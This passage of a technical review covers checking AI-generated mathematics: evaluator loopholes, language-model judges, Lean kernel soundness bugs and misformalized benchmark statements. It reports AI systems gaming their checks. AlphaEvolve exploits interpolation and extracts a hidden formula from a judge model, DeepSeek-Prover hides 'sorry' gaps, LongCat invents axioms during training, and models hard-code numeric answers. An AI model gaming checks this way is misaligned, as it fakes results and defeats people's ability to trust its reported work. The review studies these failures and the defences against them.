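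Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed-width steps. A short list of heights describes such a function completely, so no values between the samples go unchecked. The same restriction had worked on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the best known bounds.

Another exploit came from joining points with straight lines. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs of vertices that are connected by an edge. Its triangle density is the share of triples of vertices that are all connected to each other. The problem is to find the lowest triangle density that a very large graph can have at each edge density. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, so this was a test of AlphaEvolve.

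AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart of edge density against triangle density. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, a result no valid set of graphs can achieve.

The flaw appears, for example, between edge densities of 1/2 and 2/3. At 1/2, a graph can have no triangles, and at 2/3, the minimum triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between, at 7/12, the straight line joining these points gives 1/9, or about 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of about 0.119. The line passes below every possible graph there. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible.

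The repaired evaluator used a proven inequality. If some graph has edge density ρ and triangle density t, then:

- at any lower edge density, the minimum is at most t;
- at an edge density of ρ + d, the minimum is at most t + 3d.

At 7/12, the point on the right gives an upper limit of 2/9, or about 0.222, and the point on the left gives 0 + 3/12, or 0.25. The evaluator takes the smaller, 2/9. This is well above the true value of 0.119, but an overestimate is the safe kind of error, and adding more points reduces it. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

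Other problems needed similar care. In one, the goal is to find seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch each other. Rounding errors could have let nearly parallel cylinders pass the check, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide. In another, the goal is to find the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's solid at 1.84, but their rigorous calculation guarantees only that it is at least 1.81. Even that exceeds the volume of the best earlier candidate, about 1.77.

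An evaluator can also be exact but cover too few cases. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve was prompted to find a method that works on an n × n grid for every n, but the evaluator scored only grids where n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those grids, but its results on other sizes were uneven.

### When a language model does the checking

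*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Some require a finite object, which a program checks exactly. Most require a closed form, a finite formula made of standard constants and functions, for a number that people can so far only approximate. The evaluator calculates the formula's value and compares it with a reference value to up to 20 digits.

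A program that computes the number by brute-force numerical integration will also match, and so will a fraction that copies the first 20 digits. Neither is a closed form in the intended sense. The instructions forbid both, and a language-model judge checks the answers for them. The table shows how many problems each model solved, and how many answers had the right value but were rejected by the judge.

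| Model | Solved | Right value, but rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a coding agent | 10 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 4 |

Every model had more answers rejected this way than accepted. With the numerical check alone, GPT-5.4 Pro's score would have been about 51 instead of 8.

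The judge is hard to replace with an exact rule. A program could easily enforce a list of permitted operations, but the list would have to include fractions, because genuine closed forms contain them. A length limit would exclude the 20-digit fraction, but perhaps also some long, genuine formulas. Wang and colleagues admit that the judge may miss subtle loopholes and reject valid answers, so it is neither sound nor complete.

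The numerical match isn't proof either. There are roughly 10²⁵ formulas that multiply five constants by whole numbers of up to four digits, add the results and divide by another such number, so thousands of them would probably match any given number to 20 digits by accident. HorizonMath shows models at most five digits of the target, which makes it harder to fit a formula to the number. Experts also checked the benchmark's six new results, including a formula for an integral from physics that matches to 140 digits.

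In a guessing game run by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to question a cheap language model that knew it. The model was told not to reveal the function, but the programs evolved to ask questions that made it repeat the formula. Georgiev and colleagues then allowed only "yes" or "no" and counted anything else as "yes". This limited each reply to one bit of information, though the model still often answered wrongly.

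Weak verifiers can also miss good answers. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, the research group Epoch AI asks mathematicians for unsolved problems, each with a program that checks solutions. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that the benchmark lost two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". The paper mentions no exploit, so this seems to be a failure to recognize correct solutions, not gaming.

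### Is soundness what makes the difference?

The best evidence that soundness matters comes from cases where only the check changed. In the triangle problem, AlphaEvolve produced an impossible answer under one evaluator and the correct curve under another. STOKE's validator rejects some rewrites that pass its tests. In AlphaProof Nexus, unfinished sketches that a language model had rated highly would fail the final Lean check.

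A comparison between two benchmarks gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the forbidden answers on HorizonMath. Adamczewski gave the same model 100 of the OEIS conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted in Lean, and it proved or disproved 43 of them. No judge had to look for hard-coded numbers, because Lean doesn't accept numerical evidence as a proof. But the two benchmarks had different tasks and budgets. Adamczewski also didn't review the Lean statements and expects that some are wrong, so a few of the proofs may not settle the intended conjectures.

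Proof-checked systems differ from the others in more than soundness, and the first difference is the task. AlphaEvolve found 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. A short program can confirm this by comparing whole-number distances in all 227,920 triples, with no rounding. The exploits that Georgiev and colleagues describe involve approximations or a language model, not exact checks like this one. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, adds that once the checker is correct, the search can try anything. So a checker can be sound without a proof assistant such as Lean, but sound checkers are much easier to build for some tasks than for others.

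An unsound checker might also be easier to exploit if it gives a graded score rather than a yes or no. If a slightly irregular function scores slightly too high, the search can keep raising the score by making the function more irregular. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so a flawed proof that comes close to being accepted scores no better than any other rejected proof. A sound checker wouldn't have this problem even if its score were graded.

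Some of the contrast may also come from how much effort people put into the checker. Georgiev and colleagues usually spent no more than a few hours setting up a problem, whereas Adamczewski's system runs the agent, the compiler and the checker in three separate containers without network access, and many people have examined Lean's kernel over the years. Provers have exploited faults in proof-checking software too.

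Some failures are also easier to notice than others. The triangle exploit stood out because Razborov had proved what the best possible score was. On an open problem, a false improvement in the third decimal place would look like a small success. A surprising result does not always mean the evaluator is wrong, however. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues expected, but the mistake was in their own analysis.

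In HorizonMath, numerical integration produces the right number, so it would pass even a sound check of the same specification, such as a proof that the number is correct. Similarly, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order.

### When patching is enough

Weak checkers are useful because they can be used on problems that proof can't yet handle, or can handle only with great effort. AlphaEvolve raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The evaluator used rounded numbers, but the remaining overlaps were so small that a separate argument could show that an exact arrangement exists.

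For another problem, about sets that contain a line in every direction, the evaluator scored constructions on many prime numbers. A second AI system, Deep Think, then wrote a general proof for one construction found this way, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand.

Adamczewski objects that numerical verifiers also have narrow coverage, because most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement and there is no object to test. That seems right, but it is a reason to use both kinds of checker.

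The other argument for weak checkers is that people can patch an exploit once they find it. Whether this works depends on how many loopholes there are and how common each one is. Suppose one candidate in a billion is good, and each patch closes the most common remaining loophole. The numbers below are invented, but they show how much depends on the rarer loopholes:

- If the i-th loophole lets through a fraction 10⁻³/2ⁱ of all candidates, the total after k patches is 10⁻³/2ᵏ. About 20 patches bring the bad accepted candidates down to the number of good ones.
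- If it lets through 10⁻³/i², the total after k patches is about 10⁻³/k. The same result takes about a million patches.

Patching works quickly when one change removes a whole class of errors, as fixed-width steps did for the integrals and the proven inequality did for the triangles. Patching also works when a sound checker supplies counterexamples to use as new tests, as STOKE's validator does.

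Patches that ban one trick at a time are less promising, especially if a language model has to recognize the trick. A judge may reject numerical integration but miss it when it is hidden in an unfamiliar way. Someone also has to notice each exploit before banning it, and a more capable search may find loopholes that earlier ones missed. HorizonMath gives mixed evidence on that last point. The GPT models had the most rejected answers, but Wang and colleagues link this to the models attempting more problems. GPT-5.6 Sol Max also solved more problems than GPT-5.4 Pro with far fewer rejections.

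## Can the checker be trusted? Bugs in kernels, solvers and the software around them

The tricks that worked on AlphaEvolve's evaluators should not work on Lean, because the kernel's rules are exact. But the kernel and the programs it runs inside can all have bugs.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that proposed the four checks later used on the Riemann proof, argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that code written by an AI needs some tests first. It disagrees both with people who conclude that papers with Lean code must be right and with those who conclude that the code shows very little, given recent bugs in Lean and AI systems' tendency to game their rewards. In many cases, the post says, nobody has yet done the tests systematically. One such case is OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Three of the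 papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

### Five layers

The trusted computing base of a Lean proof has roughly five layers:

1. the logic, meaning the axioms and the rules for using them;
2. the kernel's code, which should apply those rules and no others;
3. the compiler, runtime, arithmetic library and hardware that run the kernel;
4. the front end, which reads the source file, runs the tactics, passes the results to the kernel and reports errors;
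5. the harness, the script around Lean that decides whether an answer counts as solved and, in training, awards the reward.

A bug in a tactic does no harm because the kernel checks whatever the tactic builds, but a bug that changes the kernel's verdict before it reaches the user is harmful. Someone who reports that "Lean accepted the proof" has usually seen only the output of the fourth or fifth layer.

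Mario Carneiro has built a model of Lean's logic inside set theory, so the logic is consistent if that set theory is. An assumption of this kind always remains, because Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The known failures, described below, are all in the other four layers, and AI systems have cheated in the outer two without anyone asking them to.

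### Fake proofs that earned credit

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a family of language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported that the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, had exploited a fault in Lean's front end. Under certain conditions, one tactic could leave a gap in a proof without the warning that `sorry` normally triggers. The kernel worked correctly, accepting the theorem only with the special axiom behind `sorry`, and Lean recorded the use of that axiom. But the usual test for unfinished proofs checks for the warning, not the record.

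In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured the effect on 659 problems from the Putnam competition. Whenever a proof compiled, they used Lean to list the axioms it depended on and rejected the proof if the `sorry` axiom was among them. They did this for two methods, independent sampling of complete proofs and tree search.

| Method and attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Solved after the axiom check |
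|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent samples, 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 |

With independent samples, four times as many attempts raised the apparent score by five problems but the real score by only one. Heavier search can thus turn a small hole in a check into a larger error in the score. The tree search, whose reward counted fake proofs as successes, produced more fakes in total, but at 128 attempts the share of fakes was about the same for both methods (43% and 44%). Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the fakes to the search procedure, and the similar shares don't support doing so.

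The same audit found no such proofs from two other provers. The trick therefore seems to be specific to one model, which probably learned it in training, rather than something any prover would find by chance.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, noticed a habit like this forming while they were training a 560-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company Meituan. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of problems it solved suddenly jumped. The harness had been checking only that each file compiled and still contained the target theorem, unaltered. The model could edit everything else. Legitimate proofs need some of that freedom, for example to add a helper lemma, but the model had learned to use it for cheats, which could include inventing its own axioms.

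The team wrote a parser that breaks each file into its grammatical parts and looks for elements that don't belong. They added it to the reward and resumed training from step 80. Then they had both the version of the model that had kept cheating and the version trained with the repaired reward write proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Cheating model, step 100 | Repaired training, step 96 |
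|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Parser also finds no cheating | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Of the cheating model's 999 accepted proofs, 713 (71%) were fake, although the model was nearly perfect by the old standard. It also produced far fewer real proofs than the other version. It may have cheated on problems it could have solved, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean it had become worse at mathematics.

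The repair didn't remove the habit completely. Of the 702 proofs from the repaired run that passed the old checks, 203 failed the new one. The parser works from a list of known tricks, so it could miss a new trick or reject a legitimate proof that looks odd. The counts in the last row depend on the parser.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

A bug in the kernel is more serious, because reading the list of axioms doesn't reveal it. The best-known case involves the Collatz conjecture, which is that you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving the number when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.

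On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI help, that "disproved" it. The file contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated data-type definitions. An ill-formed expression hidden in that part, which the rules of Lean's logic forbid, led to a proof of "False".

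Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of "False" and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because the front end checks the part that the kernel skipped. An exploit had to use Lean's metaprogramming, code that builds definitions and sends them directly to the kernel.

Nanoda had a different bug instead. Its developers had fixed it about a week earlier, but the version that accepted the file was a week old and still had it. The file used the first bug to get past Lean and the second to get past Nanoda. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of Nanoda's bug.

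Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, takes the episode as evidence against storing proofs for a second program to recheck (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got through a kernel. He prefers a design that goes back to Robin Milner, in which the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. Such a system needs no stored proof, and Paulson argues that it can also have a smaller kernel. He grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, keeps a public list of its own soundness bugs.

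Paulson's observation was soon out of date. In September, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, and Nanoda rejected both known exploits for it. But his doubt about independent checkers is partly justified, because how well they protect depends on the kind of threat.

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, for unrelated reasons. Both then accept a proof with an accidental error about once in a trillion such proofs. An attacker, however, can find a bug in each kernel separately, then write a proof that exploits both. The work of finding the bugs adds up instead of multiplying, though combining them in one proof takes extra effort. A prover in training has a harder task than this attacker if its only feedback is whether every kernel accepted its proof, because a proof that exploits only one kernel's bug gets the same zero reward as any other failure.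 If the prover can run the kernels itself, it no longer has this disadvantage.

### Eight bugs in eight weeks

The Collatz file was one of a series of discoveries, most of them made public between July and September 2026. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, dated July 22, describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug was fairly harmless because an exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel, where code could already make Lean accept a bad proof in cruder ways.

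The Collatz bug was worse because it worked even against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from a possibly dishonest source, according to Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.32.2. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, from August, list three soundness fixes besides these two. One of those three bugs could also get past Comparator unless the user ran an external checker too.

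Then came three that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after testing Lean with the company's internal models. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.34.0, dated September 14, describe them:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons and combined them, so that its answer to a question could depend on what it had compared before. This is the bug whose exploits Nanoda rejected.
- One test answered "no" when it met a malformed expression, instead of rejecting it, and so the kernel skipped a later safeguard. Nanoda had the same fault. The developers believe that lean4lean, another independent kernel, did not.
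- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the memory of the running kernel. Kernels that don't use that runtime were safe.

Each of the three bugs allowed a proof of "False", and each needed deliberately constructed input. Lean's developers say that this matters for proofs from an untrusted source, not for people who only check their own work. A laboratory that trains a model on millions of proof attempts and rewards whatever passes therefore has more reason to worry than a mathematician who writes Lean by hand, because the model is an untrusted source.

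That makes eight soundness bugs in or around the kernel in under eight weeks. Each fix makes Lean safer, but more bugs probably remain, since the search kept finding them for two months. The notes call OpenAI's work adversarial testing, so these particular bugs are evidence of what AI systems can find when told to look for bugs, not of what a prover does on its own.

### When the machine underneath is wrong

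The overflowing counter belongs to the third layer, the software and hardware that run the kernel. So does GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Since version 4.34.0, Lean has required a recent release of GMP because bugs in older ones can, in rare cases, lead to unsound results.

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault in this layer while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a proof of the theorem, a few lines long, that Lean marks as correct. The fault was in a function for cutting up text, whose compiled version gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic for some extreme inputs. A proof can use the definition to prove one answer and run the compiled code to prove another, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

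Lean lets a proof run compiled code to save time, but the theorem then depends on an extra axiom stating that the compiled result is correct. The fake proof of Fermat's theorem relies on this axiom, not on a kernel bug, so a checker that allows only the three standard axioms rejects it. Anyone who allows the fourth adds the whole compiler to the trusted computing base.

### Solvers and descriptions of processors

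Superoptimizers also have a trusted computing base. STOKE's validator depends on its formulas for x86 instructions, the code that combines them and an SMT solver, and no program as small as Lean's kernel checks the result.

SMT solvers have soundness bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports one in the part of cvc5, a widely used solver, that handles finite field arithmetic. A misplaced overflow check could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. TBTL found the bug while testing its verifier for such programs.

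A superoptimizer will accept a faulty rewrite if its solver wrongly reports that no input makes the two programs differ. The opposite error is easy to catch, because the solver must supply an input on which the programs supposedly differ, and running both on it exposes the mistake. One remedy for the dangerous error is to have the solver print a proof that no input makes the programs differ, which a smaller program can check. This certificate removes the solver from the trusted base, but the formulas it is given must still be trusted.

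The formulas that describe processor instructions can also be wrong. In 2016, Stefan Heule and colleagues worked out formulas for x86 instructions automatically and compared them with handwritten ones. The two sets disagreed on 50 instructions, and the handwritten formula was wrong in every case. Such an error can put a bug into a program that is then proved correct. CryptOpt's developers proved their equivalence checker correct, but CryptOpt still has to assume a description of what the processor does. Running the finished code on real hardware helps because it tests the description and the program together.

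### Checking the proof again

For Lean, the simplest defence is to ignore what the front end printed and recheck the result. AlphaProof Nexus uses SafeVerify to compare a submission with a trusted copy of the theorem and to catch added axioms. SafeVerify also rechecks every declaration in the submission with a new kernel and confirms that the definitions the theorem relies on are unchanged. This would stop DeepSeek's hidden gaps and any proof that rests on an invented axiom. The user still has to trust the kernel and SafeVerify.

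Comparator does the same job with an extra precaution. A compiled Lean file can contain executable code, so loading one from a hostile source is risky. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox and exports the definitions and proofs as non-executable data. It then compares that data with the trusted statement and never loads the compiled file. Users must still trust the exporter, the sandbox and the kernel.

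Checking a proof with several kernels reduces the dependence on any one of them. Nanoda alone would have missed one of the three OpenAI bugs, but Nanoda and lean4lean together would apparently have stopped all three. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command in Lean 4.35.0, released in October, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Its strictest mode runs four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that halts if it detects memory corruption, whereas the ordinary version might continue and give a wrong answer.

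The most ambitious defence is to prove that a kernel is correct. Carneiro's lean4lean is a kernel written in Lean, and a proof that it follows Lean's rules is in progress. In August the proof did not yet cover the kind of data-type definitions that the Collatz file exploited, and lean4lean had copied the official kernel's code for them, including the bug. De Moura argues, plausibly, that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug, but a partial proof gives no protection against bugs in the code it does not cover.

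Con-leche, one of the four additional kernels, has a complete proof of consistency. The proof shows that whatever the kernel accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of "False". Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

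This is somewhat circular, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But the proof would be worthless only if it exploited a bug in that kernel, and all the known exploits took deliberate effort. The argument also assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler and runtime execute con-leche correctly. To reduce the reliance on the compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. For compiler or runtime bugs to make both checkers accept a wrong proof, two unrelated compilers or runtimes would have to fail on it in compatible ways.

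Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, checks proofs in the simpler logic of a proof assistant called HOL Light. Its correctness proof extends further, down to the machine code, because its developers used a compiler that is itself proved correct. Candle can't check Lean proofs, so it is an alternative to Lean's kernels rather than an additional check on their results. Users of any of these checkers must still trust the processor.

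Checking a proof with more kernels does not help if the theorem is the wrong one. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) describes a test with a deliberately misleading, easily proved version of Goldbach's conjecture. All six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator rightly accepted the proof.

### A worked protocol: OEIS Open

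Epoch AI's benchmark OEIS Open, from August 2026, applies these defences to AI agents. The agents try to prove or disprove the 492 conjectures that Google DeepMind had translated for AlphaProof Nexus. Each agent can run any command on its own computer, so it could tamper with Mathlib, the problem file or Lean itself.

Adamczewski assumes that it might, and divides the work between three isolated containers without network access:

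1. In the first, the agent works on its proof. Only the source text of the finished proof leaves this container, so an altered copy of Lean or Mathlib stays behind.
2. The second has a clean copy of Lean and compiles the proof. Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile, so if a submission contains an attack, it goes off here, away from the program that gives the verdict.
3. The third compiles Epoch's own copy of the conjecture, receives the compiled proof and runs SafeVerify on the pair.

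This design blocks all the kinds of cheating in the DeepSeek and LongCat cases, as well as the short proof of Fermat's theorem. Adamczewski notes that it still depends on Lean's kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between containers. The paper's abstract describes the evaluation as secure against cheating by language models, which is a little strong. The study appeared before Lean 4.34.0 fixed the three bugs that OpenAI's models had found, so the kernel it relied on probably had at least those. It is unclear whether an agent with a budget of $50 per conjecture would find and exploit one. Epoch has published the accepted proofs, so anyone can check them with newer kernels.

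With that budget, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%, while GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus had settled 44, or 9%, at a similar cost per success. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a budget of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%. In the main runs, a solved conjecture cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model. A more elaborate agent and a library of 476,000 papers made no difference to the scores.

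Adamczewski also rechecked all of Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator. It rejected the solutions to five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of time or memory, which changed the score to 144. The two tools, written separately for the same purpose, gave different results on seven of the 492 conjectures. Epoch plans to use Comparator from now on.

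In another case, the kernel accepted a valid proof of a formal statement that did not match the original conjecture. The conjecture, from 2016, holds that two sequences from different sources are the same apart from a shift, but the Lean version defines the second sequence by copying the first. The proof is therefore trivial and settles nothing about the original question.

### A bet on 48 hours

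Two specialists have put $256 on whether all this will be enough. One is a formal-methods researcher. The other is a Lean metaprogrammer, who writes and reviews programs that generate and inspect Lean code. The researcher wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

- people discuss it because it claims a significant result;
- it passes Comparator;
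- at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it;
- it turns out to be flawed, through either a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean, and finding the flaw takes at least 48 hours.

The researcher argues that companies will use Lean heavily in training, because it is close to an ideal source of rewards for reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. By this argument, a model that learns to get past both Lean and the monitors around it may also have learned to fool people. The researcher, who has a background in security, adds that nobody can ever guarantee that a computer is secure, since some attacks have exploited even the physics of memory chips. In LongCat's training, cheating rose sharply within about 80 steps, which supports the claim that reinforcement learning produces models that cheat. It is weaker evidence that such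 models may learn to fool people, since the cheats were crude enough for a simple parser to find hundreds of them.

The metaprogrammer agrees that models will cheat and expects more soundness bugs, but he doubts that an exploit can stay hidden once experts start looking. To pass Comparator, an exploit has to survive as plain data, which people can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine however they like. An exploit usually fits one specific gap and looks wrong under every other kind of inspection. In the Collatz file, for instance, writing out the faulty definition as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel, and a program could apply that test to every definition in a file. Making a false proof look normal under every such test is much harder than getting it past the kernels.

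The metaprogrammer seems to have the better case on bugs in Lean, and that case has grown stronger since October, when Lean gained its additional kernels. But the Collatz file is not a very good test of it, because reviewers knew that a disproof of a famous conjecture was probably wrong, and everyone who examined this one, including Claude, could tell that it cheated. A false proof of something people already believe, spread over millions of lines, would arouse much less suspicion. The Lean organizations endorsed the Riemann proof within a day, well inside the bet's 48 hours, relying on automated checks of the kind a successful exploit would have to defeat.

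The bet also covers subtle misstatements, which the metaprogrammer admits he has thought less about. These look like the researcher's best chance of winning, because extra kernels don't catch them and a misstated theorem can pass every test for malformed proofs if its proof is well formed.

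## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement as written, so people still have to judge whether that statement is the intended one, even when several kernels accept the proof. Comparator and SafeVerify check that the proved Lean statement matches a trusted copy, but they can't detect an error in the trusted copy itself.

A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't mean what the informal one meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Suppose a translator declares a, b, c and n to be natural numbers, requires n ≥ 3, and claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement looks right at first glance, and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A prover could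 use that example to disprove the formal statement, and the kernel would be right to accept the disproof, even though it doesn't disprove Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Small slips that change the meaning

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects many such mistakes from the problem sets used to test AI provers. Some come from default values. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean and Mathlib supply a value where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined.

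| Expression | Ordinary mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3, as natural numbers | −1 | 0 |
| 1 / 2, as natural numbers | one half | 0 |
| 2 / 0 | undefined | 0 |
| √(−1), as a real number | undefined | 0 |
| log 0 | undefined | 0 |

These conventions are consistent, but a translator who forgets them can turn a true statement into a false one. One problem gives the formula P = t² − 12t + 180 and asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, P equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version made t a natural number, so 4 − 24 became 0 and P became 180. In that version P is 180 on all six days, so the theorem "P = 160 exactly when t = 2" is false.

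In another problem, the task is to find how two sets are related. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M as well as the number 1. With Lean's subtraction, however, b = 1, 2, 3 and 4 all give 5, so N is the set 5, 10, 17 and so on. The Lean theorem is that M lies inside N, which is false because 2 is in M but not in this N, and N lies inside M instead.

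Other slips make a problem easier. An exercise asks for a proof that every group of order 312 has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version omits the conditions on p, so taking p = 1 is enough to prove it. A school problem defines a new operation, a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ, and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. One Lean version drops the operation and states only that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, which leaves only arithmetic to check.

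A translator who omits part of the conclusion makes a problem easier. Omitting a hypothesis makes the theorem cover more cases, so it is harder to prove and may be false, like the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that omissions typically make a problem easier, but that does not hold for omitted hypotheses.

### A word with period zero

An omission can also make the hypotheses contradict each other. A problem proposed for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns a repeating infinite word W made of the letters a and b. W has period N if shifting it by N places leaves it unchanged, so W(z + N) = W(z) for every position z. For example, the word …ababab… has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on, and its minimal period is 2.

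In the problem, the minimal period N of W is greater than 2ⁿ, for some positive whole number n. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, originally expressed "minimal period N" with two hypotheses:

- W has period N.
- For every natural number N′ smaller than N, W does not have period N′.

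The second hypothesis looks like the definition of "minimal". But N′ can be 0, and every word has period 0, because shifting a word by no places leaves it unchanged. A model's proof used this as follows:

1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2. N is greater than 2ⁿ, so N is greater than 0.
2. The second hypothesis therefore applies to N′ = 0, which means that W does not have period 0.
3. But W(z + 0) = W(z) for every z, so W does have period 0.
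4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the existence of n ubiquitous words.

The same argument would prove that W has a billion ubiquitous words, or that it has none. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem covers only words that satisfy both hypotheses, and no such words exist. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected it.

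### An audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to detect possible cases and ran them on five benchmarks and their forks, the modified copies that other groups maintain. Together, these 13 variants contain 10,318 problems.

Some of the programs try to prove that a statement is faulty, either by finding values that satisfy the hypotheses but violate the conclusion or by deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses. Other programs look for risky operations. When one finds a division a / b, for instance, it tries to prove that b can't be zero and issues a warning if it fails.

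The programs reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate of a fault. About half of these appear to be axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom in a problem file is a serious defect, because a prover can cite it instead of proving anything, but it doesn't show that the translation is wrong. The programs found concrete counterexamples to 79 statements, including duplicates.

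None of these counts is an error rate. The audit covered seven variants of the miniF2F benchmark, so it could count the same fault several times, and one problem can trigger several warnings. A warning may also be false. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 pointed to real problems. In the other 13 cases, the statement already excluded the dangerous values in a way the program had failed to detect. But the programs don't compare the statement with the original problem, so they can't detect that a translator has dropped half of the question.

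Faults in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 statements whose proven faults made them impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. They also found that the provers scored higher on the original ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, than on a version in which people had repaired weakened statements. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can therefore give a plausible score even though some of its statements are impossible to prove and others are easier than intended.

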